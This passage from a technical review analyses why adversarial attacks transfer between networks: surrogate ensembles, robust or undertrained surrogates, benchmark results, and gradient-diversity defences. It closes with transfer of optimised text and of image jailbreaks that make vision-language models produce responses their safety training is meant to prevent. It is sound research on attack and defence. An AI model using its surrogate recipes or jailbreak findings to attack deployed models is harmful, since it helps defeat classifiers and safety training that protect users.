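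This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it may seem, because success isn't proportional to the cosine and most S-shaped curves look straight in the middle. The two laws differ clearly only with several hundred surrogates, and success rates may be close to 100% by then. For untargeted attacks, *Scaling Laws* had to reduce the budget to 2 brightness levels to keep success rates from getting that high early.

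The paper also proves that, for surrogates drawn independently from one distribution, the gap between the attack's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The geometric formula approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ from below at the same rate once $k$ is large. But a logarithm grows without limit, so the straight line can only describe the middle of the range.

*Scaling Laws* found the straight line only with attacks that reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients or favour directions on which the surrogates agree. With plain averaging, success still rose with the number of surrogates, but by less. The paper attributes this to "gradient conflict", in which adding networks shrank the averaged gradient towards zero and stalled the attack.

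Part of this shrinking is expected and harmless. For $\rho = 0.03$, the mean of 30 gradients of length 1 has length 0.25, but it points in a better direction than any one of them. The plain attack in this comparison also rescales each gradient and uses only the signs of the result, so a short gradient shouldn't slow it down. The stalling is more likely related to how the gradients change during the attack, which a formula for a single point doesn't cover.

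The perturbations also looked more like the chosen object as the number of surrogates grew. This fits the idea that networks learn some of the same features of the data, and that averaging makes these features more visible relative to the patterns specific to each network.

### Different surrogates and repeated ones

Adding surrogates helps less when they resemble each other. Four networks with an average cosine of 0.5 between their input gradients count as only 1.6 independent ones, since $4/(1+3\times 0.5) = 1.6$. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by proving an upper limit on how far an attack falls short on unseen networks. The limit is tighter when the surrogates are more numerous, less complex and less dependent on each other.

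An attacker doesn't have to use all the surrogates at every step, because an iterated attack adds up its steps. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) compared using all four surrogates at every step with using only some of them. Using three at a time gave the same average success rate on eight target networks, 45.2%, and cut memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. With two at a time, the success rate was 44.4% and the attack took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4.

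Collecting several surrogates from one training run takes even less compute. One such method, LGV, continues training a finished network at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a single, better-trained surrogate on CIFAR-10. They ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Attacks using a standard ResNet-18 succeeded 36.4% of the time, and attacks using a collection of LGV copies made from it succeeded 53.4% of the time. The success rate was 64.5% with a single ResNet-18 trained with sharpness-aware minimization and a penalty on output sensitivity.

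Adding copies can even make attacks less successful. When Zhang and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained with sharpness-aware minimization and made the copies by ordinary training, untargeted attack success on VGG-16 fell from 65.0% to 57.2%. The extra training probably undid what made the network a good surrogate. In the formula, it lowered $a$, and copies from a single run are too similar to make up for that.

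### Slightly robust surrogates

A single surrogate whose gradient consists entirely of the shared part reaches the same cosine with an ordinary target that averaging more and more ordinary surrogates approaches. If the shared part makes up a fraction $q$ of the squared length of the surrogate's gradient, that cosine is $\sqrt{q\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.03$, raising $q$ from 3% to 11% has the same effect as using four ordinary surrogates. Averaging over noisy copies of an image aims to raise $q$ during the attack, but an attacker can also raise it beforehand by training a different surrogate.

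One option is to use a surrogate that has had weak adversarial training. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50s that others had adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. They attacked one ImageNet image from each of 1,000 categories, chose target labels at random, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels.

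| Training budget of the surrogate | Xception | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 45.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 56.1% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Xception and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and ViT and CLIP are vision transformers. A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Attack success peaked at about this budget for every convolutional target and at a larger budget for the transformers.

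The standard surrogate's 45.9% is far above the 5% or less that Liu and colleagues got from single surrogates in 2016. Much of that improvement comes from the attack. Springer and colleagues took 300 steps, transformed the image before each one, and raised the logit of the chosen label directly. When they used the usual cross-entropy loss with the same surrogate, success on Xception was only 10.4%. The slightly robust surrogate raised that to 54.0%, so a better surrogate helps even with a weaker loss.

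Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features that each network uses. A slightly robust network still uses a broad range of the non-robust features that standard networks rely on, so an attack on it changes features that many other networks use. With stronger adversarial training, the surrogate uses fewer of these features, so the attack changes fewer of them. All of the surrogates were ResNet-50s, so the best budget may differ for other architectures.

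### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall geometrically. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives), where lower values mean a smoother network. As they increased the budget of adversarial training, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while the gradient cosine with standard targets fell steadily. A small budget therefore makes the network much smoother with little loss of similarity, but increasing it further reduces similarity and adds hardly any smoothness.

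The same explanation applies to other ways of training a surrogate. In the table, the surrogate is always a ResNet-18 and the target is a standard VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. Budgets are given in brightness levels per pixel value.

| Training of the surrogate | Gradient cosine | Untargeted, 4 levels | Untargeted, 8 levels | Targeted, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 32.7% |
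| Weak adversarial training | 0.139 | 50.3% | 82.7% | 52.4% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 62.8% |
| Penalty on output sensitivity | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| The last two combined | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 77.6% |

The second and third surrogates have almost the same cosine as the standard one but transfer much better, so the cosine at the original image can't fully explain the difference. Both are smoother, so a direction that harms the target at the start stays useful for longer.

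A comparison of the two penalties suggests that the starting direction matters most for small perturbations, while for larger ones it also matters how far that direction remains useful. The penalty on output sensitivity gives the higher cosine and does 10 points better at 4 levels, but the penalty on the input gradient is slightly ahead at 8 levels. Across all their CIFAR-10 surrogates, Zhang and colleagues found that as the budget grew from 4 to 16 levels, the correlation between gradient cosine and success on VGG-16 fell from 0.92 to 0.82, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

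Together, the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in attack success, depending on the dataset, target and budget. The surrogate's accuracy was only weakly related to success. These surrogates come from a few training methods at several strengths, so they aren't independent cases, and the percentages may be lower for a more varied collection.

The combined method's cosine of 0.219 is about what the ensemble formula gives for three standard surrogates, if every pair of standard networks has a cosine of 0.141. One well-trained surrogate can therefore replace a small ensemble, at least by this measure.

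Altering the training data had the opposite effect. At 8 levels, untargeted success on VGG-16 fell from 71.4% to 15.7% with the strongest CutMix setting, 27.6% with Mixup, 46.8% with label smoothing and 53.1% with Cutout. Mild Cutout made almost no difference. Many of these alterations make a network more accurate on new images, even though they can make it a much worse surrogate.

Copying the target's training method also doesn't help when that method alters the data. The input gradients of a Mixup surrogate have a cosine of 0.160 with those of a Mixup target, compared with only 0.038 for a standard surrogate. Yet attacks from the standard surrogate fooled a Mixup target on 69% of images, while those from the Mixup surrogate fooled it on 54%. This is the study's clearest case of the surrogate with the higher cosine producing the weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, Mixup mostly makes networks less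 smooth, which may outweigh the better starting direction.

Smoothness alone is also a poor guide. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from simpler surrogates, which tend to be smoother, but strong adversarial training produces very smooth networks from which attacks transfer badly. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimization usually gave better transfer than either penalty, although its surrogates were less smooth, but on ImageNette the penalties usually gave better transfer.

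An attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness but not the cosine similarity between its input gradients and those of a hidden target. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared training methods on pairs of their own networks and chose the combination that did well on both smoothness and gradient similarity. This assumes that the hidden target resembles the networks they compared.

### Stopping early and aligning with a second network

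An attacker can also get a better surrogate by training it less. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a copy of each surrogate after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, computed attacks on these copies, and tested the attacks on fully trained networks of five designs. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of about 13 brightness levels, the targets classified 2% to 6% of images correctly when the attacks were computed on the best early copy, and 16% to 27% when they were computed on the fully trained surrogate.

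Attacks from one ResNet-18 on another worked best with copies saved after roughly 20 to 40 training passes, while validation loss was lowest after 80 to 89. Miller and Vosoughi chose the best copy after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gain a little. But for nearly all the attacks, the same copy worked best whatever the target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other networks.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. The basic iterated attack, computed on a copy of the surrogate from early in training, left the target models classifying 2% to 6% of images correctly. A more elaborate attack that also manipulates the surrogate's hidden layers left 9% to 17% correct when computed on the fully trained network. Early stopping helped less consistently on ImageNet. It made a DenseNet-121 surrogate much more effective, reducing a ResNet-18's accuracy under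 attack from 17% to 5%, but made a MobileNetV2 surrogate slightly less effective against three of five targets.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the gain to lower curvature and to gradients that are less specific to the surrogate. The result refines a finding by Wu and colleagues, who got poor transfer from LeNet, an inaccurate network. An early copy of a ResNet-18 is also less accurate than the finished one, but it appears to have learned the patterns that other networks use before the finer detail of its own loss surface.

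Model alignment, a method from 2023, starts from an already trained surrogate instead. The attacker independently trains a second network, the "witness", and then fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its predictions closer to the witness's, without using the hidden target. This should discourage the surrogate from relying on patterns that the witness doesn't use, though it doesn't guarantee that their gradients match. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, attacks made with an aligned ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 95.8% of images, compared with 57.9% for attacks made with the ordinary ResNet-50.

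### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under common conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, let attacks change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels, and usually ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. The surrogate was a ResNet-50 unless a method needed something else. The targets included convolutional networks, transformers and five defences.

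The benchmark's overall averages include each attack's success on its own surrogates. This favors the ensembles, because four of the targets are their surrogates. The table therefore gives untargeted success averaged over only the four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which none of these attacks used as surrogates.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | ResNet-50 | 22.8% |
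| Momentum attack, plain averaging | Four convolutional networks | 54.4% |
| CWA | Four convolutional networks | 39.7% |
| Model alignment | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 59.2% |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 81.6% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 82.0% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 94.8% |

The momentum attack works iteratively, adding part of the previous steps' direction to each new gradient. MEF looks for adversarial examples in flat regions of the loss surface. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient follows changes in an image's probability under the training data. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

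Attacks using four surrogates succeed more than twice as often as attacks using one, but several methods that use a single ResNet-50 succeed even more often. These single-network methods don't necessarily use less computation, because the benchmark limits the number of steps and some attacks compute many gradients per step. An attacker with a fixed amount of computation therefore can't tell from the ranking whether to use more networks or more versions of the image.

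Wang and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that plain averaging is inferior to methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or reduce the disagreement between their gradients. Of the four such methods they cite, only AdaEA has a higher overall average than plain averaging, by 0.3 points. CWA, which favours directions on which the surrogates agree, is 7 points below plain averaging. Yet *Scaling Laws* used an attack based on CWA for its main results. Perhaps such methods help only with many surrogates or in targeted attacks, but neither study tests this directly.

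The benchmark also shows that many papers compared their attacks with weak ones. One attack, VMI-FGSM, corrects each gradient using the average gradient of nearby images, and averages 52.7% overall. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after it, and ten of them do worse. Several papers introduced attacks that transform the image but compared them only with attacks that don't, although transformations generally help. A new attack's reported gain may therefore be weak evidence that it improves on the best earlier one.

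Targeted attacks in the benchmark can run for up to 300 steps. With only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T, the most successful method that transforms the image, made VGG-16 give the chosen label on 80.5% of images and Swin on 84.3%. Targeted transfer between standard networks therefore no longer requires an ensemble. The same attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images against an adversarially trained network.

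Untargeted attacks on that adversarially trained network also gained little from more surrogates. The momentum attack on a single ResNet-50 succeeded 40.6% of the time, and plain averaging over four networks succeeded 43.4% of the time. Even the weakest attacks reached almost 40%, so most of these successes are probably images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. Averaging can amplify only what the surrogates share with the target, and the gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks have very little in common. Changing the surrogate helped more, with DRA reaching 70.8%. Springer and colleagues likewise found that targeted attacks on standard surrogates didn't transfer to adversarially trained networks, but that success rose substantially as they made the surrogate more robust.

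## Training networks to disagree as a defence

Transfer attacks work because the surrogate and the hidden network are similar. A defender who controls training can try to remove this similarity by penalising a network whenever its input gradients point in the same direction as another network's.

### Adding the gradient cosine to the loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained $N$ networks together on the loss

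$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_i, x, y) \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} e^{\cos(g_a,\, g_b)}$$

where $g_a$ is the input gradient of network $a$ at the training image $x$. The sum of exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine between any two of the networks, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to classification. Five networks form ten pairs, so the logarithm is 3.30 if all their gradients are identical and 2.30 if all are at right angles.

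Reducing this loss requires computing how each weight affects the input gradient. This worked poorly with ordinary ReLU neurons, which leave many entries of the gradient at exactly zero, so Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of each negative value.

Defenders use such penalties for two purposes. One is to stop a single change to an input from fooling most of the networks in an ensemble, which classify each input together. The other is to make a network that a developer publishes a poor surrogate for one the developer runs in private. An attacker may well have the weights of every network in an ensemble, whereas a private network only has to withstand attackers who never see it.

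### Testing whether the angle causes transfer

Comparisons of existing networks can't show that a high gradient cosine causes attacks to transfer, because the networks differ in other ways too. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) therefore controlled the cosine during training. They trained 16 pairs of LeNets on MNIST, eight for parallel gradients and eight for orthogonal ones, and ran an iterated attack on one network of each pair. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal pairs. Those rates count only attacks that would also get past a detector that flags disagreement between the two networks.

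That is a large effect, but the experiment had no ordinary pairs for comparison. A follow-up by Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, included them. It used 20 pairs for each training goal and kept gradient lengths similar within each pair. For orthogonal pairs, it penalised the squared cosine between the gradients, because minimising the plain cosine would push the cosine towards −1. The CW attack in the table, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change to an input that makes the surrogate misclassify it with high confidence. The transfer rates are averages over attacks in both directions between the networks in a pair.

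| Training goal | Gradient cosine | Transfer, iterated attack | Transfer, CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 29% | 5% |
| Parallel | not given | 73% | 69% |
| Orthogonal | 0.002 | 13% | 2% |
| Opposed | −0.91 | 46% | 47% |

Orthogonal training roughly halved transfer relative to ordinary training, so the angle between gradients matters. But most of the gap between 92% and 17% probably came from parallel training, which makes two networks far more alike than ordinary training does.

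By the first-order rule, when two networks have opposed gradients, an attack on one should make the other more confident in the true label. Surprisingly, these attacks transferred better than those between ordinary pairs. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients were not opposed enough, or that the attack moved the input past a peak in the target's confidence, to where that confidence was lower. Even without an experiment, the second explanation seems likely to me in one respect, because opposed gradients can't persist everywhere.

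Both networks lose confidence in "3" along any path from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7, so their gradients must agree somewhere on that path. The penalty applies only at the training images, and the iterated attack could change each pixel by up to 1.0, which is the full brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

### A private network that differs from the published one

In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) froze a trained reference network and trained a second one of the same architecture. They added the penalty, $\lambda$ times the cosine between the two networks' gradients, to the second network's loss. The table compares networks trained this way at $\lambda = 30$ with ordinary retrained ones.

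| Network | Dataset | Cosine, ordinary | Cosine, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.007 | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 91.4% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.522 | 0.012 | 58.1% | 55.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty made VGG-11 55.8% more robust to a momentum attack with a budget of about 13 brightness levels, but ResNet-20 only 22.4% and ResNet-32 only 17.4% more robust. Jalwana and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the ResNets' skip connections, which are known to help attacks transfer. But VGG-11 also started with far more similarity for the penalty to remove.

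The ImageNet result is weak evidence about independently trained networks, because Jalwana and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained VGG-16. Training several networks from scratch would have taken too much compute. The copies therefore started with a cosine of 0.522, whereas separately trained ImageNet networks have cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. The penalty mostly removed similarity that the copies had inherited from the pretrained network.

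The penalised VGG-16 also did better than the ordinary one against attacks computed on a ResNet-34, a DenseNet-161 and a SqueezeNet, none of which had served as its reference. Perhaps moving its gradient away from one network's gradient also moves it away from those of other networks. The penalty may also have made the gradients shorter or smoother, which would help against any surrogate.

None of these attackers responded to the defence, but *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies one who does. The target was Magika, a network that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had released Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so attacks on it were white-box, and changing 13 bytes of a file misled it in 90% of cases.

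An obvious remedy is to run a privately retrained copy. With a different seed, attacks that changed 10 bytes transferred only 35% of the time, but attackers who trained more surrogates of their own came close to white-box success. Nasr and colleagues then tried "similarity unpairing", which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had proposed in 2023. The developer starts from the private network and fine-tunes a copy for release on

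$$L(\theta', x, y) + \lambda \cos(g', g)$$

where $g'$ and $g$ are the gradients of the released and the private network. The private network stays as it was, so users lose no accuracy, and the released one lost little.

Unpairing made attacks from the released network alone less effective. The attackers then fine-tuned more versions of the released network with the same kind of penalty and attacked all of them together. As they added versions, the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate fell sharply. This fits the geometry, because the penalty only keeps the private network's gradient away from the released network's. The gradients of the attackers' other networks can still be close to it.

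Gmail adopted a different defence, which uses a secret key to scramble the input with one round of the AES cipher before it reaches the network. Attackers can't learn the key from training data, even if they copy the training method. Attackers with 512 surrogates trained with other keys succeeded only about 20% of the time, even when they changed 50 bytes.

### How far an ensemble can disagree

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their penalty on ensembles of five networks. The attacker trained five ordinary networks of the same architecture on the same data. In the tests with ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels, the ordinary ensemble classified 8.6% of images correctly under the most successful attack, and the penalised ensemble 50.0%. At about 23 levels, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%.

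Training on adversarial examples made on other networks worked better than the penalty. Under a momentum attack at 8 levels, 66.5% of images were still classified correctly with this training, compared with 50.0% with the penalty. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by one point instead of five. Adding the penalty to this training raised the 66.5% to 74.1%.

There is a limit to how much the members of an ensemble can disagree. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be their gradients scaled to length 1, and let $\bar c$ be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of the sum can't be negative:

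$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|_2^2 = k + k(k-1)\,\bar c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar c \ge -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Two networks can have exactly opposite input gradients, which gives a cosine similarity of −1. The lowest possible average cosine similarity between pairs rises to −0.5 for three networks, −0.25 for five and −0.1 for eleven. The gradients in a large ensemble can therefore be only slightly more opposed, on average, than perpendicular ones.

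Making the members' gradients orthogonal does little to stop an attacker who has the whole ensemble. If the attacker targets $k$ members and every pair of their gradients has cosine $c$, the sum of those gradients has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+(k-1)c)/k}$ with each one. The table shows how long a step in this direction must be to affect every targeted member as strongly as a step of length 1 along that member's own gradient. If an ensemble of five decides by majority vote, the attacker needs to fool only three members.

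| Cosine of every pair | Step for all five | Step for three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (typical for CIFAR-10) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.03 (typical for ImageNet) | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| −0.25 (the limit) | impossible | 2.4 |

The gradients of ImageNet networks are already nearly orthogonal, so making them perfectly orthogonal would lengthen the step for all five by only 6%. Liu and colleagues fooled single ImageNet networks with changes of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels, and 2.2 times that is still less than 4 levels. Adam and colleagues similarly concluded that, for two networks, orthogonality at most doubles the perturbation by their measure, which is unlikely to help when the original perturbation is invisible.

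At the limit the gradients sum to zero, so to first order no change to the input can raise all five losses at once. An attacker can still target three members and ignore the other two. MORA, a 2022 attack cited in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), reweights ensemble members instead of treating them equally.

### Penalising roughness as well

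The cosine at a training image constrains the gradients at that one point, and an iterated attack leaves the point after its first step. The bounds in *TRS* accordingly depend on smoothness as well as on similarity, and its training method penalises both. For each pair of networks $F$ and $G$ it adds

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_F, g_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le r}\Big(\|\nabla L_F(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla L_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

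The absolute value makes right angles the goal, because two networks with opposed gradients would contradict each other. The other term penalises the length of the gradients at the point near $x$ where they are longest. Gradient length is a stand-in for smoothness, which is hard to penalise directly.

*TRS* compared several ensembles under white-box attack. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble still classified correctly. DVERGE is an earlier method that trains an ensemble's members to rely on different non-robust features.

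| Ensemble | One step, 5 levels | 50 steps, 2.5 levels | 50 steps, 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| *TRS*, cosine term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine, plus gradient length at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| *TRS*, both terms | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the cosine term alone, the ensemble classified more than half the images correctly after a one-step attack, but none after an attack that took fifty smaller steps with half the budget. The penalty had made the gradient at the original image less useful for finding harmful images, but had not moved them further away. Penalising gradient length at the original image helped somewhat, and searching the neighbourhood around it helped much more.

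The full method also did best against transfer attacks. When attacks changed pixels by up to about 15 brightness levels, it still classified more than 25% of images correctly, while every other ensemble classified less than 6% correctly. It is less clear how much of this comes from disagreement. Shorter gradients weaken any attack, and the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the cosine term when *TRS* tested them separately. Smoothness and disagreement also conflict to some extent, since adversarially trained networks are smooth but have unusually similar gradients.

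### Attackers who know the defence

The results in the same table come from re-evaluating Kariyappa and Qureshi's method. Their ensemble had withstood transfer attacks on half the images with perturbations of up to 8 levels, but an attacker with access to its weights reduced its accuracy to 8.3% with perturbations only a third that size. This doesn't refute Kariyappa and Qureshi, who claimed protection only against transfer attacks, but it does rule out using the penalty alone where the weights may leak.

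ADP, which diversifies the members' predictions instead of their gradients, also proved less robust than people thought. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that attacks with more iterations had already shown this, and in the *TRS* comparison ADP classified 0.1% of images correctly after 50 attack steps at 5 levels.

In an early case from 2018, Adam and colleagues defended a LeNet by switching noise-removing modules inside it on and off at random. The gradients of some arrangements were far from parallel. The CW attack fooled this defence on 14.0% of images when it ignored the modules and on 98.4% when it took them into account. Adam and colleagues explain that an iterated attack can alternate between arrangements until it has fooled them all, even if their gradients are orthogonal.

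*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) leaves an ImageNet classifier unchanged and puts four small trainable filters in front of it, choosing among them at random. The filters' training loss includes squared cosines between the gradients that pass through different filters, so an attacker who averages over the random choices should get conflicting signals.

Against attackers who didn't know about the filters, a ResNet with DRIFT classified 76.2% of images correctly at 4 brightness levels. An adaptive attack that averaged gradients over the filters lowered this to 53.8%, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, lowered it to 50.1%. Without the cosine penalties, the averaging attack left only 3.7% correct, so the penalties provided nearly all the protection in these tests.

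The protection may not be real. To first order, four orthogonal gradients only double the step an attacker needs, and ordinary ImageNet networks fail when pixels change by little more than one brightness level. A joint attack within 4 levels should therefore exist for most images. The attacks may have failed to find it because the averaged gradient was too unreliable to follow.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for this by comparing the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss along random directions. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as evidence that the gradients are informative. But the median gradient length was 1.67, which gives a slope of only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.004, along a random direction in 150,528 dimensions. The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope they were checking. Their proof also has a gap. It bounds transfer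 by the squared cosine, but the first-order effect it starts from is proportional to the cosine itself, which is ten times larger at a cosine of 0.1.

Another defence shows how far such figures can fall. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines the intermediate layers of one network at several noisy resolutions. It has no gradient penalty, but it relies on a similar mix of averaging and randomness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that this mix hid the useful gradients from standard attacks. Adaptive attacks cut its accuracy at 8 levels from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (The re-evaluation needed correcting too: a bug in its first version had allowed perturbations ten times too large.)

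### The cost in accuracy

Orthogonal training lowered the accuracy of LeNets on MNIST by about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 3 to 6 points, both for Jalwana and colleagues' single networks and for Kariyappa and Qureshi's ensembles. The drop seems to be larger on harder tasks, which makes sense if networks learn the same useful features from the data. When two networks rely on the same feature, both gradients have a component along it, which makes their cosine positive. To remove that component, at least one network has to stop relying on the feature. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* describes the resulting trade-off, in which an ensemble pushed to maximum diversity may fit the data poorly and one that fits very closely may lose its diversity.

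Networks can also satisfy the penalty while still relying on the same features. Suppose that 4% of each gradient's squared length lies along a shared feature. If another 4% lies along a direction in which natural images hardly vary, with opposite signs in the two networks, the cosine drops from 0.04 to 0. Accuracy doesn't fall, and a change to the shared feature still harms both networks' predictions. An attacker who adds the two gradients cancels the opposed parts and keeps the shared one.

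Nobody seems to have measured how often training takes this route, but some results fit it. Jalwana and colleagues' heat maps show orthogonal networks attending to roughly the same parts of an image as the reference network, such as a dog's face. It would also explain how the cosine-only ensemble in *TRS* could meet its training goal and still fail on every image under an iterated attack. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment could test for it. If a network can learn real categories from adversarial examples made on one member, and those examples rarely fool the other members, the members have learned different features. If the examples transfer as soon as the attacker takes larger or more careful steps, the penalty has probably only hidden what the members share.

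## Transfer between language models and between vision-language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Language models generate text, and vision-language models generate text about an image. Attacks transfer between these models too, but less predictably. Some image perturbations computed on freely available networks work on recent commercial models, while others fail on a model built from the same parts as the surrogate.

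### Gradients over text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, the token's embedding, and computes everything else from these vectors. The loss has a gradient $g$ with respect to the embedding $e_a$ of token $a$, but an attacker who can only supply text can't take a small step along it, because the points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. The attacker can only jump from one token to another. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by roughly

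$$g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

This estimate ranks the possible replacements, but the jump is long, so the linear approximation can be badly wrong. The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to pick candidates, then runs the model to find out which of them works. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute. The prediction can be inexact because the attacker uses the true loss to make the final choice.

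The gradient cosine is also harder to define for text. Two language models usually have different embeddings, often of different lengths, so their gradients belong to different spaces and have no angle between them. A researcher could instead compare how the models rank the same token replacements, but if their tokenizers differ, the comparison covers only the tokens they share.

Optimised text transfers, at least between classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that short word sequences could cause errors on many inputs and on more than one model. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tested sequences computed on an LSTM, an older kind of text network. They lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained transformer, by 14% to 51%. Between two LSTMs trained on different collections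 of film reviews, the drop was 18% to 34%. These classifiers only decide whether a review is positive or negative, so any error gives the attacker the only possible wrong label.

Results for models that write text are less consistent. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that optimised text transferred unreliably between chat models, and particularly badly to models trained on human preferences. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) obtained transferable text without using gradients, so transfer doesn't require following a surrogate's gradient.

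### Image perturbations that work on one model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connector converts these into vectors the language model can use like token embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the text. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can follow the input gradient as with a classifier.

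Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 models. They optimised images to make a model give set responses that safety training is meant to prevent. The loss was the negative log-probability of those responses, computed through the whole model. The images always worked on the model they were optimised on but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared its encoder or language model.

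Adding surrogates did not improve transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against three different groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it, and optimising for eight models took about as many steps as for one. With classifiers, averaging over surrogates strengthens the components their gradients share. If the same is true here, the gradients for this objective share almost nothing. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured losses and attack success, not the angles between gradients.

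Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Three models started from the same weights as the attacked model but were trained on additional data. The attack raised their scores for harmful responses from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tested the image on the same model after three passes. The score was only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Attacking eight closely related models together raised the score on most of the others to near the maximum.

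The exception was a model that started from the same weights but was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together. No attack transferred to it, even from eight related models. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

The chain rule shows why a shared encoder may not be enough. The input gradient of model $k$ is

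$$\nabla_x L_k = J(x)^{\top} r_k$$

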